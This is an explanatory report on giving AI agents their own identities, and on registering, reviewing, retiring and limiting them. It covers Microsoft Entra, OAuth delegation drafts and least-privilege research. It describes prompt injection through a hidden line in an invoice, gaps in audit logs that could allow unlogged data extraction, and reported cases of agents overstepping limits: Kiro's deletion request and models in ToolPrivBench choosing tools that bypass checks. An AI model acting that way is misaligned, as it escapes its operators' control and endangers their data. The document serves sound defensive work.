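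Conditional Access policy plans, also in preview, let administrators define a requirement once and apply it to both people and agents. They include templates for agents. A policy for users can easily miss an agent's user account, so a single plan that covers both should prevent some mistakes.

### Amazon, Google and Okta

Amazon and Google start from the accounts their clouds already give to programs. On Amazon's cloud, a program usually takes on a role that supplies temporary credentials. Amazon's AgentCore service adds an identity for each agent and a vault for the tokens the agent uses with other services. On Google Cloud, a hosted agent can run on one of the service accounts described earlier. On either cloud, a developer who gives several agents the same role or service account again cannot tell them apart.

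A company that uses several clouds has agents in several directories, and Microsoft (2026) wants Entra to cover them all. It announced in November that agents from Amazon, Google, Salesforce, OpenAI, Anthropic and other suppliers would automatically get an Entra Agent ID when a company connects those platforms to Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. The rollout was due to finish in December. Connections to supported platforms no longer need a stored secret.

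An agent on Amazon's cloud then has two identities, which control different things. The Entra identity puts the agent in a common list and lets the company apply supported policies to it. But if the agent reads an Amazon database using an Amazon role, disabling the Entra identity presumably doesn't cut off that access, so someone has to change the role as well. Microsoft says the features vary by platform, so a company should test what each agent can still access after its Entra identity is disabled.

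Okta sells a directory that companies use to sign in to many suppliers' applications. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI agents, contrasts how Okta and Entra exchange tokens. Entra exchanges tokens within one tenant and includes the actor in the token it issues. This suits an agent whose data is all in Microsoft's services. It helps less when Ana's agent needs to call a supplier's system in another organization's directory, because that call requires the standards covered later.

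### What the new entry changes

The clearest gain is for agents that used to borrow somebody's account. In the disputed Amazon incident, the coding agent Kiro worked with an engineer's role, which had broader permissions than expected. If Kiro had had its own identity and a narrower role, its request to delete the environment could have been refused without reducing the engineer's access. Ben's leave agent could benefit in the same way if it looked up records under its own identity and the personnel database released only leave balances to it. Giving the agent a directory entry probably wouldn't be enough, because if Ben left the lookup tool on his own credentials, the database would still treat its requests as his.

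Separate identities also improve attribution, provided that systems log them. A token with Ana as subject and the invoice agent as actor lets a file store log both names. If the file store logs only the subject, its log will still show that Ana opened the file. Even a log with both names doesn't show whether the agent opened the salary spreadsheet because Ana asked for it or because it followed an instruction in an invoice.

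Separate identities make revocation simpler because the company can stop one agent without changing Ana's password or breaking other programs that share a key. If Drift had used such identities, its former customers could have disabled Drift's identity when they stopped using the product, though somebody would still have had to remember to do so.

A separate identity does much less for an agent that works with its user's rights. Requests prompted by the hidden line in the invoice would still pass every check. The file store could use the agent's name to apply a stricter rule, as in Red Hat's design, but someone would first have to decide which of Ana's 40,000 files the invoice agent may use. Until the file store enforces such a rule, the agent can open all of them under its own name.

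## From 2026: registering, reviewing and retiring agents

A company can give an agent its own directory entry and still not know why the agent exists, who needs it or when its access should end. Companies answer these questions for employees when they join, change jobs and leave, and suppliers have started to offer a similar process for agents. In what follows, Ben is responsible for the invoice agent at Ana's company.

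### Finding and registering the agent

The company first has to find out that the agent exists. Microsoft warns that without a central inventory, a security team can't determine which agents are active, who created them or what data they use. If the invoice agent isn't on any list, nobody will review it or think to switch it off after an attack.

Microsoft's inventory, the registry in Agent 365, lists agents' data sources and permissions and identifies agents whose owner has left. It also imports agents from other suppliers' platforms once a company connects those platforms. In November 2026, Microsoft announced that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since the product's launch in May.

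That number shows that registration is easy and widespread, but it is weak evidence of control. It doesn't show how many of the agents are in use, have a current owner or have ever been reviewed. Synchronisation adds agents from connected platforms to the registry, so an entry doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a decision about the agent. The share of all agents that are registered is also unknown, because nobody can count the agents that no registry has found. Microsoft's announcement lists "who owns each agent" among the questions that arise at this scale.

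A registry needs to record whose credentials each tool or flow uses. Otherwise, it could list Ben's leave agent with the right owner and purpose but not show that the agent runs on his credentials. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026), which advertises software for mapping these links, notes that an automated flow can also run on connections stored inside it, whoever triggers it.

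Registers also change. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* warned customers that agents registered only through an older interface would stop working unless they were registered again by 15 June 2026. A company without a good list of its agents might have learned that it had missed one only when the agent's work, such as processing invoices, stopped.

### A sponsor and an end date

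Microsoft distinguishes an agent's owner, who manages its settings and credentials, from its sponsor, who answers for its purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. Every new agent identity must have a sponsor, but owners are optional. Without a sponsor, nobody is responsible for noticing, for example, that an invoice agent is no longer needed because the company has changed its accounting system.

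The requirement guarantees a named sponsor, but not that the sponsor oversees the agent. If a user creates an agent through an application and doesn't name a sponsor, that user becomes the sponsor by default. A sponsor can also be a guest from outside the company, or a group in which every member has a sponsor's rights. In a large group, each member can easily assume that someone else is paying attention.

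The agent then needs access. Microsoft recommends access packages, which are bundles of group memberships, permissions and directory roles that a company can approve together. The agent can request a package through its own code, Ben can request one for it, or an administrator can assign one directly. According to Microsoft, Ben gets a notice as the package's end date approaches. He can ask for an extension, which may need new approval. If he does nothing, the agent loses that access.

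Unlike an overshared file, which stays open until somebody acts, the invoice agent loses its access unless somebody acts. The agent may therefore stop working while Ben is on holiday, but that risk seems acceptable for most agents if a second sponsor also gets the notice.

The end date applies only to the access in the package. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that permissions an administrator grants directly have no expiry, approval or audit controls. Scopes that the agent inherits from its blueprint are also granted separately, so they presumably outlast the package. Assigning a package directly skips approval too. Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Default Inactivity Policy*, a log of documentation changes, records that Microsoft removed a statement implying otherwise. It also describes a preview report comparing agents' access with their assigned packages,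 which should help administrators find grants made outside the process.

### Reviewing what the agent still needs

A review checks whether the company still needs the agent and whether the agent still needs all its access. Without a review, a permission that Ben requested for a one-off data migration may still be there two years later.

In May 2026, Microsoft staff told customers that they could require sponsors or owners to verify their agents periodically, but that these reviews were "handled manually". Microsoft has since previewed policies that call for regular reconfirmation and can trigger action against agents that aren't reconfirmed. Entra Diff also describes a preview policy for inactive agents, which administrators have to enable. It notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455.

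Inactivity is a rough guide to whether anyone needs an agent. An agent used only each January to prepare the annual budget would be turned off before it was needed again, though an owner could turn it back on. An agent that emails a daily report nobody reads would never count as inactive. The notices go to owners, but Microsoft doesn't require every agent to have one, so a company that uses the policy should set the fallback recipients the policy allows.

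Sponsors can disable an agent but can't turn it back on, so Ben would need an owner or administrator to undo a mistake. This may make sponsors reluctant to disable an agent they are unsure about.

Reviewers can now approve or deny a whole access package, and a denial removes everything in it. If one package lets the invoice agent read invoices and send mail, a reviewer who objects only to the mail has to either leave both permissions in place or remove both and break the agent. Companies would get more useful reviews from smaller packages.

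### When the sponsor leaves

If Ben leaves the company, his sponsorship of the invoice agent passes automatically to his manager, who may never have heard of the agent. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that this transfer happens without notice unless the company sets up workflows to announce it. Microsoft offers two workflow tasks for this, which email the manager and any co-sponsors. Even with the emails, a few departures could leave one senior manager responsible for hundreds of agents, with no real oversight of them even though each has a valid sponsor in the directory.

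Administrators must transfer ownership in the Agent 365 registry separately. Pentyala (2026) demonstrates a rule that finds ownerless agents and reassigns them in bulk to the former owner's manager. The rule covers only agents built with Agent Builder, the simple tool inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, and works only if the directory records a manager. Administrators can also reassign agents one at a time, but Microsoft supports this only for agents built with Agent Builder or Copilot Studio.

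Transferring an agent can widen access, because the new owner receives every file the previous owner uploaded to it. If Ben had uploaded a salary spreadsheet, his successor could open it. If the agent's tools run on Ben's stored sign-in, changing the owner in the registry presumably doesn't replace that sign-in. The tools will then fail when the company closes Ben's account. If the company forgets to close it, as Varonis' figures on former employees' accounts suggest many do, the agent will keep working with Ben's access after he has left.

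### Switching the agent off

An administrator who blocks an agent in the registry may not stop it everywhere, because the effect depends on where the agent was built. Blocking an agent built in SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry affects only its availability in Copilot Chat. The registry's delete button works only for agents built in Agent Builder, and it also permanently removes their files.

An agent with several directory entries can also be only partly retired. Rencore sells governance software that keeps its own inventory of agents in Agent 365 and checks that inventory for inconsistencies. Its *Policies for Microsoft Agent 365* includes a check for agents whose user account is disabled while their agent identity is still active. Such an agent looks retired to colleagues because its mailbox and Teams presence are gone, but it can still get tokens and use its application permissions. Administrators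 can block or reassign an agent in Microsoft's registry and use a check like Rencore's to find out whether the job is complete.

For the invoice agent, a complete retirement would go roughly like this:

1. An administrator disables the agent identity and waits a few weeks to see whether anything breaks.
2. The administrator removes its access packages and direct grants.
3. Someone revokes the keys and tokens it holds at other services, such as the accounting system.
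4. The blueprint's owner removes the blueprint's credential if no other agent uses it.
5. The administrator deletes the identity and keeps the logs.

Step 3 is the easiest to miss because those keys aren't in Microsoft's directory. Drift's former customers had missed it.

### Telling Ana's actions from her agent's

If somebody opens the salary spreadsheet, an investigator needs to know who asked for it, which agent (if any) carried out the request, and whose permissions the file store applied. The access record also needs an identifier that links it to the conversation or event that started the agent.

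| How the file was opened | Account the file store sees | What the investigator also needs |
|---|---|---|
| By Ana | Ana's | A sign that no agent was involved |
| By an agent on Ana's behalf | Ana's | The agent's ID |
| By an agent with Ben's credentials | Ben's | The agent's ID, and the conversation in which Ana asked |
| By an agent with a shared key | The key's | Which program used the key, and who asked that program |

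At least some Microsoft 365 logs now have a field for the agent, which distinguishes the cases in the first two rows. In a May 2026 test described in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber had an agent send an email on a user's behalf. The mail system's record listed both the user and the agent.

The IP address in that record belonged to Microsoft, so Graeber had to find the real one in a second log. A third log showed how the agent had got its token. No field in it directly showed that the agent was working for a user, so he inferred this from two fields that marked the software as an agent and the subject as not an agent. The agent also hadn't saved a copy of the message to Sent Items, where the user could have found it.

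Changes to the directory were harder to attribute. In another test, Graeber had an agent add a secret to a blueprint that wasn't its own, which could give someone control of every agent under that blueprint. The audit log labelled the agent "notAgentic", and only the sign-in log identified it correctly. He suggested the feature was unfinished because Agent ID was still in preview, but Microsoft dates general availability to six days before the test. Microsoft now documents the label as the way to spot agents in the audit log. A company should make a harmless change with a test agent and check what the audit log records.

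Existing alerts may miss agents even when their activity is labelled correctly. Microsoft records agents' activity under its existing categories for applications, service principals and users, and marks it with new values. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that companies' existing monitoring rules don't recognise those values. In Microsoft Foundry, unpublished agents in the same project also share an identity, so Microsoft's directory doesn't distinguish them until they are published.

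Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of change to an agent that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged but that produced no log entries in August 2025. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's sign-in requirement, turned off its conversation log, published it and extracted its data anonymously. Copilot's usual interaction records, which Microsoft says include the agent's ID and the files used, wouldn't have covered the extraction because they require a signed-in user.

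Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025, but Datadog found in later tests that two weren't logging consistently, including the one for sign-in changes. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it couldn't reproduce this. Datadog sells security monitoring, but its account is detailed and Microsoft had confirmed the original fault. In *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, Asböck (2026) found another gap: the log recorded when some agents were blocked, but not when SharePoint agents or Microsoft's prebuilt ones were. An investigator therefore can't treat a missing entry as proof that nobody changed an agent.

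### Whether people can keep up

Microsoft argues that governance of agents has to be "automated, scalable, and policy-driven". It sells the automation, so the claim is worth checking with invented numbers. If a company has 10,000 agents and reviews each one for ten minutes every quarter, the reviews take about 6,700 hours a year, or roughly four full-time jobs, which is a lot for a central security team. If 2,000 sponsors review five agents each, every sponsor spends a little over three hours a year.

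The time required therefore doesn't rule out human review, provided that companies spread the work and sponsors do it. It is doubtful that sponsors will, because most organisations in CoreView's survey were already putting off or limiting reviews of people's access, and agents give the same reviewers more work.

Ten minutes is also enough only to decide whether an agent is still useful. To work out its effective access, Ben would have to check its direct grants, its blueprint, the credentials behind each tool and any keys it can read. If that took an hour per agent, the company would need more than twenty full-time reviewers.

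Software is much better suited to that part. In March 2026, Microsoft described rules that look for agents with no owner, long inactivity or policy violations, then notify someone or disable the agent. Microsoft also monitors agent identities for unusual behaviour, such as a jump in sign-ins or access to unfamiliar resources. This monitoring could catch the invoice agent if it suddenly began reading personnel files. It would be less likely to catch an agent that routinely reads finance files and sends mail if it one day sent the wrong file to the wrong person.

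Someone who knows the work should decide whether an agent's purpose still justifies its access. Microsoft has an agent that helps with access reviews in general. According to Daily.Entra.News' *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2025), it gathers evidence and saves recommendations under its own identity, but the final decisions are made under the reviewer's identity. If a reviewer accepts forty recommendations in a minute, the log will show forty decisions by that reviewer. A company could check how carefully its reviewers work by adding a few test agents with plainly excessive access and counting how many the reviewers reject.

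## From 2025: standards for passing authority between agents and organisations

Ana's company can review and disable agents in its own directory, but it has no such control over a supplier's systems. Suppose Ana asks the invoice agent whether a supplier has delivered the goods it is charging for. The invoice agent passes the question to an order agent, which calls a service the supplier runs. The supplier has never dealt with either agent but has to decide whether to release the data.

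### The tokens at each step

With the token exchange standard described earlier, the tokens could look like this (the scopes are invented):

| Who presents the token | Issuer | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actors | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent, to the order agent | Ana's company | Ana | Invoice agent | None | Read and amend orders |
| Order agent, to the supplier's authorization server | Ana's company | Ana | Order agent | Invoice agent | Read orders |
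| Order agent, to the supplier's order service | The supplier | Ana's account there | Order agent | Invoice agent, if the supplier records it | Read order 771 |

The scopes follow the rule of attenuation, which says that authority may shrink but never grow as it is passed on. If Sᵢ is the scope in row i and U is what Ana may do at the supplier, the order agent's effective access there is

E = U ∩ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃.

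If someone has hidden an instruction in order 771 telling the agent to cancel it, the supplier will refuse, because the last token only allows reading.

The exchange standard does not require scopes to shrink. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, approved *Agentic Identity and Access Management* on 20 March 2026. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* states that scope should narrow at each hop and must never exceed the delegating principal's effective permissions. An organisation should also set a maximum length for the chains it controls, and keep an agent's own rights separate from those it uses for someone else. Without that separation, the order agent could become a confused deputy by using its own right to amend orders for a caller who may only read them.

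The coalition also warns that two agents may together do something neither could do alone. For example, an agent that can read salary files and another that can send mail outside the company could together send salary data to outsiders. Attenuation doesn't prevent this if each agent got its authority from a separate grant.

### Access through a shared sign-in provider

The second and third rows of the table need the supplier to accept a token from Ana's company. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, describe a way to arrange this when both sides already trust the same identity provider for single sign-on, which lets Ana open several companies' applications with her work account. It works like this:

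1. Ana signs in to an application, which receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. The application sends the statement to the identity provider and asks for access at the supplier.
3. If the company's policy allows it, the identity provider returns a signed grant addressed to the supplier's authorization server.
4. The supplier's server matches Ana to a local account, applies its own policy and issues an access token.
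5. The application uses that token at the order service.

Ana doesn't have to approve anything at the supplier, and her company can refuse the connection centrally. In an ordinary OAuth connection between two applications, she would have to approve it, and her company's identity provider wouldn't see it. With a central record of such connections, Drift's former customers might have noticed that they still had one open.

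The design fits a single application better than a chain of agents. The grant must name Ana and the client acting for her, while extensions handle any record of delegation between agents. Ana also signed in to the invoice agent's application, not the order agent's, and she may have gone home by the time the order agent needs a grant. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a short-lived token that lets the identity provider issue a further grant after the user has left.

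*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes the more general method behind this design. The method also works without a sign-in statement, but it leaves many details for the two organisations to settle.

### What the supplier can verify

The order service can check that the supplier's authorization server issued the token, that the token hasn't expired and that it covers order 771. In Parecki and colleagues' design, the service trusts Ana's identity provider only indirectly, through the supplier's authorization server. The supplier therefore relies on the company to identify Ana and the agents that took part. If the company's server recorded the wrong agent, nothing in the final token would reveal the mistake.

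South (2025) goes further in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used standard for signing in. South argues that the last service must be able to cryptographically verify the whole path back to the user, not only the agent making the request. This would help the supplier detect a forged chain, but it still wouldn't show whether the agent looked for order 771 because Ana wanted it or because of a hidden line in an invoice.

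The supplier can check much less if the order agent uses the supplier's website through a browser. South points out that such agents bypass the controls on APIs and are nearly impossible to tell apart from their users. The Web Bot Auth proposal would let an agent's platform sign the agent's requests. The supplier would then know which platform's agent was visiting, but not what Ana had allowed it to do.

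### Proposals for identifying the agent

Other proposals focus on how an agent gets its authority or proves its identity. According to *Overlaying Governance*, South and colleagues proposed an OAuth extension with an explicit token for delegating a user's authority to an agent. Their approach, authenticated delegation, lets companies keep their existing sign-in systems.

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) first requires the user's approval. In the August 2025 version, the approval request includes a field that identifies the specific agent to the authorization server. In Entra, by contrast, an administrator approves the agent's permissions beforehand. Asking the user gives them more say but adds another screen to click through.

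In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running program. Each agent gets exactly one identifier and short-lived credentials tied to a cryptographic key. The language model must never have access to those credentials, so a prompt injection can't make it reveal them. Kasselman and colleagues also reject fixed API keys for agents.

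Their draft also recommends transaction tokens for calls between a system's internal services. If the order agent consists of several small programs, they can pass along a token that works only for reading order 771. An attacker who finds the token in a log can't use it to read order 772.

Workload identity is harder to use between organisations. South notes that SPIFFE, a common system for issuing such identities, relies on control of the infrastructure where the program runs. Ana's company can check its own servers, but the supplier can't check them.

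For agents that need more assurance, the Coalition for Secure AI wants the identity tied to a signed record of the agent's code, with a check at run time that the loaded code matches. This could catch an attacker who replaced the agent's software but kept its credentials. The coalition's summary proposes a short-lived identity, but a later section contradicts this by recommending one that lasts for the agent's whole life. An investigator would probably want both a lasting identity for the agent and a separate one for each run.

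Most of these proposals are drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardised OAuth. A draft lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it, and it carries more weight once a working group has adopted it.

| Draft | Version and date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayaka and Senarath: approval that names the agent | 02, 25 August 2025 | Expired on 26 February 2026 |
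| Parecki and colleagues: access through a shared identity provider | 04, 21 May 2026 | Adopted by the OAuth group; due to expire on 22 November 2026 unless renewed |
| Schwenkschuster and colleagues: chaining across organisations | 14, 2 June 2026 | Adopted by the OAuth group |
| Kasselman and colleagues: workload identity for agents | 03, 6 July 2026 | Adopted by the workload identity group, WIMSE, which by September had replaced it with its own draft |
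| McGuinness: grants after the user has left | 00, 3 August 2026 | Individual proposal |

The shared identity provider design seems closest to practical use. Parecki (2026) told the OAuth group that version 04 reflected feedback from several implementers who were building parts of it. A company buying a product based on any of these drafts should still ask which version it follows, because the details can change.

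### Whether agents need new protocols

Kasselman and colleagues think existing standards cover most of what agents need. They worry that separate teams are reinventing old mechanisms in incompatible ways. At a June meeting of the workload identity group, recorded in IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Kasselman argued that AI is software and that "we are not starting from scratch". Campbell added that OAuth looks simple but has many security edge cases. Designers of a new protocol would have to rediscover them, probably through real attacks.

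Existing standards are also further along in adoption. Participants at the meeting shared documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake for workload identity federation, which lets a program use an identity from one system to get access to another. The supplier in Ana's example is more likely to extend an authorization server it already runs than to install a new kind for one customer's agents.

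The best argument for new standards is that agents choose their actions and partners as they work. *Overlaying Governance* points out that a token's contents are fixed once a server issues it, while an agent may choose an action that no scope lists. A chain of agents would also need several nested tokens. Sarker (2026) finds that neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, defines delegation chains that a recipient can verify cryptographically. Sarker concludes that some new protocol work is necessary.

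South takes a middle position. OAuth works well when one organisation controls everything and the user is present, as when an employee's assistant queries the company's own customer database. It may be inadequate when an agent crosses organisations, works for days without its user or serves several people at once.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the people proposing new protocols for how agents talk to each other were not proposing to replace OAuth. In July 2026, the IETF held a meeting in Vienna on forming a working group for agent communication (IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), still a draft). The request for the meeting, IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols*, called for agents to get tokens with scopes tied to specific operations, but left any extensions of existing protocols to the groups already responsible for them. The IETF's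 slides likewise referred questions about agent identity to the workload identity group and questions about authorization to the OAuth group.

Extending OAuth looks like the better choice for authorization, since a new protocol would still need a way for the supplier to trust Ana's company. But the existing standards aren't easy to use. At the June meeting, Yaron Sheffer said that Kasselman and colleagues' draft felt like a "shopping list of standards" and didn't make clear how workload identity and OAuth fit together. This is a serious problem because developers can already get OAuth wrong, as Zhou and colleagues' tests of MCP servers showed. Paul Carleton, who spoke about MCP at the meeting, asked for specific example deployments, which would probably help developers more than another specification.

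### Narrowing a token along the way

There are two main ways to narrow a token's authority. One is token exchange, in which the order agent asks an authorization server for a narrower token. The server can apply the company's current policy and refuse the request, but each exchange adds a delay and requires the server to be available.

Other formats let the holder narrow a token without contacting anyone. South names two, Biscuits and Macaroons. With a macaroon, the holder adds a restriction such as "order 771 only" and computes a new signature from the old signature and the restriction. An agent that receives only the new version can add further restrictions, but it can't remove earlier ones because it can't recover the old signature. This suits agents that find each other as they work, but is less suitable when the company needs to cancel access quickly, because the issuer may not know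 that the narrower token exists.

Both methods need a way to tell whether one scope is narrower than another. "Read order 771" is clearly narrower than "read orders", but the supplier may call its scope "customer history", which could include prices and complaints that Ana's company never meant the agent to see. *Overlaying Governance* concludes that the ordering of scopes depends on the field and doesn't offer a general ordering, so somebody who knows both systems has to decide which of the supplier's scopes match the company's.

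### Cancelling access along the chain

South calls revocation along such chains largely unsolved. Cancelling a token doesn't by itself cancel the tokens a service has already obtained with it.

Suppose each of the three tokens in Ana's example lasts ten minutes and her company cancels the invoice agent's access at noon. If the company's server checks for cancellations when it exchanges tokens, it issues no new grants after noon. But the order agent may have received a grant at 11:59, which it can redeem at the supplier until 12:09 for a token that works until 12:19. Without that check, access could last until 12:29. A refresh token from the supplier could extend access for much longer.

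The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one organisation notify another that it has withdrawn access. Kasselman and colleagues require recipients to act on a notice "without undue delay", but organisations can choose whether to subscribe. The Coalition for Secure AI says that cancelling one delegation should cancel everything that depends on it. This only works if the supplier subscribes to these notices, so Ana's company should require that in the contract and test it.

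South also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. If the order agent's token allows five requests, a thief can make at most five, even if the cancellation arrives late. An agent can do a lot in ten minutes, so a limit on requests may protect more than a short lifetime does. The supplier would have to count requests across all its servers.

Cancelling a token also leaves the agent's registration in place. South wants companies to delete a retired agent's identity and send that deletion to every connected service. They would do this with an extended version of SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across systems. For the invoice agent, this could automate part of the search for keys and tokens at other services.

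### A live record of delegations

*Overlaying Governance* avoids much of the delay by looking up the current delegations at every request instead of relying on those recorded in an earlier token. The company stores its delegations as a graph, in which a link from Ana to the invoice agent means the agent may act for her. The links can carry conditions, such as an expiry time or a requirement that the agent run inside the company's network.

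The paper proves that an agent a can get permission r on an object o only if there is a person u for whom all of these hold:

- u has permission r on o under the company's ordinary rules;
- an unbroken chain of currently valid delegations leads from u to a;
- a has an active session in a part of the organisation that covers o.

Removing a link therefore takes effect at the next check, unless another person and chain also satisfy the conditions. If Ana withdraws her delegation at noon, the access the order agent had through her ends at noon, not at 12:19.

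The added delay is modest. In tests on a laptop, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds, even with about 786,000 stored relations. In the larger tests, the average check took roughly twice as long as in the same system without agents, because a few checks were much slower. The data was synthetic, so a real company could see different figures.

The proof assumes the company has set up its permission rules as the model requires, and the protection works only if every request goes through the check. The design also assumes a central authority that all the agents can reach. It would work well between Ana's two agents, but the supplier's order service is outside it and would still rely on tokens. A company could use the graph internally and consult it before issuing each grant to an outsider.

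### When users get too many requests

Asking Ana to approve every step would keep her in control only if she read the requests. In South's example, an analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks. The agent may make hundreds of changes in seconds, and nobody can properly consider that many approval prompts.

South suggests that the company set limits beforehand, such as a maximum budget and a list of approved targets, and ask a person only about unusual requests. This is much more practical, but it grants some authority before anyone knows whether the agent will need it, which conflicts with least privilege. Parecki and colleagues' design also spares Ana a prompt by moving the decision to her company's policy.

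For the requests that remain, South and Kasselman and colleagues both recommend an OpenID standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent asks the authorization server for approval, and the server contacts the user separately, for example through a phone app. The agent can do other work while it waits. Kasselman and colleagues say a click in the agent's own window isn't enough, and the approval has to produce a grant from the authorization server.

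That rule would have helped in the ServiceNow case, because a request sent to the real administrator's phone would have given them a chance to refuse. But CIBA only covers requests that the client starts. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that this fits badly when approval is needed partway through a task, and that it may require more design work.

### One agent in a shared channel

South describes a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salaries because the officer can, so it may reveal them to other members of the channel. Microsoft warns of the same weakness in its Channel Agent, and South finds no widely used protocol that solves it. An OAuth token normally represents one user, and none of the IETF drafts in the table is designed to represent everyone who will read an answer.

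The graph in *Overlaying Governance* doesn't solve the problem either, and in one respect makes it worse. Its rule requires only that some person with access has delegated to the agent. If Ana and the financial officer both delegate to the same agent, and S is what the agent's sessions cover, its effective access is

E = (U₁ ∪ U₂) ∩ S.

The check covers whether the agent may open a file but not which user it is working for at that moment. Even a private question from Ana could therefore get an answer based on the officer's files. The company could prevent this by giving the agent a separate identity for each user.

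When answering in a channel, the agent should use only files that every member may open, the same condition as for the shared identity described earlier. The company can enforce this in its own code by checking every member's permissions before the agent uses a file. At 7 milliseconds per check, checking a channel of 50 people would add about a third of a second per file. Changes in membership are harder to handle, because someone who joins the channel next week can usually read today's answers, including any that drew on files they aren't allowed to open.

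## From 2025: research on limiting access to the task at hand

A correctly identified agent with a properly delegated token may still have far more access than its task requires. Ana's agent needs 3 files to check one invoice but can open 40,000. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warned in July that organisations were deploying agents faster than their authorization models were evolving. Researchers have tested several ways to work out a smaller set of permissions for each task.

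### Working out what a task needs

Suppose Ana types "Check Harland's October invoice". The task needs the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's contract, but her request mentions only the first. The order number is on the invoice, so no system can list all three files until something has read that invoice.

Let P be the actions that a system permits for this task. Effective access becomes

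E = U ∩ S ∩ P,

and P can be too large or too small. If the system permits Harland's whole folder of, say, 60 files, 57 of them are excess, which is still a huge improvement on 39,997. If it permits exactly three files but Harland agreed new prices in a later amendment, the agent lacks a document it needs. It may ask for the amendment if the contract mentions one. Otherwise it will compare the invoice with the old prices and tell Ana that a correct invoice is wrong. A limit that is too narrow can therefore cause a bad answer without anyone seeing a refusal.

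Suppliers' scopes are often too coarse to express P. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 11 randomly chosen applications and concluded that Google's scopes lack detail, so applications have to fetch raw data and filter it themselves. A component between the agent and the file store therefore usually has to enforce the narrower limit.

### Agents that pick the stronger tool

The figures on unused permissions cited earlier date from before most companies had agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* takes the 1% figure from a 2023 Microsoft report on cloud permissions and the 99.8% figure from a 2022 study of GitHub workflows by Koishybayev and colleagues. Neither source covers office files.

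Agents may use the excess permissions that people rarely use. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. In each, the agent has three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager, which it can do through the personnel system, with its usual checks, or by writing directly to the database and bypassing them. The ordinary tools fail at first with temporary errors, such as a lost connection.

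Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool too early, before trying all the ordinary ones, in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Models did this more often when ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in 5 scenarios, in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

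The leading developers have since released newer models, which may do better. The scenarios also guarantee that an ordinary tool will eventually work, which a real agent can't be sure of. But the pattern is a concern for anyone who wants to restrict agents, because an agent that is refused may look for a stronger tool. PocketOS's agent reportedly did something similar when it hit a credentials problem.

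The easiest remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models in October. They added a short label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, which halved the rate for that model. Irrelevant labels that gave response times in the same format had no such effect.

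With labels alone, though, most models mainly delayed choosing a powerful tool until each ordinary one had failed once. Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary. In the best case, the share of scenarios that the agent completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Because that leaves nearly half of the scenarios, Parkinson and colleagues recommend adding labels to enforced limits. The labels also have to come from a trusted source, since whoever writes a tool's description could call a dangerous tool harmless.

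### Progent: rules for each tool call

Many developers would have to add enforced limits themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the agent frameworks it audited control which tools an agent has but, by default, don't authorize each call.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a checkpoint for this purpose. Its rules cover both the tool and its inputs, so a rule can allow Slack messages to Alice and nobody else. In the version of May 2026, it works like this:

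1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the first set of rules, P.
2. Ordinary code checks every call that the agent proposes. It blocks any call that no rule allows and sends the agent an error message, so the agent can try something else.
3. After a call, a model considers whether the rules need to change. It makes this first decision without seeing the result of the call, which may contain an attacker's text. If a change seems necessary, it then reads the result and proposes new rules, P′.
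4. A solver, which is a program that tests logical conditions, checks whether P′ ⊆ P. If so, the new rules permit nothing extra and take effect at once. Otherwise they need approval.

For Ana's task, the first rules might allow only a search for Harland's October invoice. Once the agent has read the invoice, the model proposes access to the order and the contract, which needs approval. If the invoice also contains a hidden line about the salary spreadsheet, the model may propose access to that too. The solver identifies both proposals as expansions, but it can't determine which one Ana's task requires. Progent prevents a misled model from widening access without approval, but whoever approves expansions must decide whether the task requires them.

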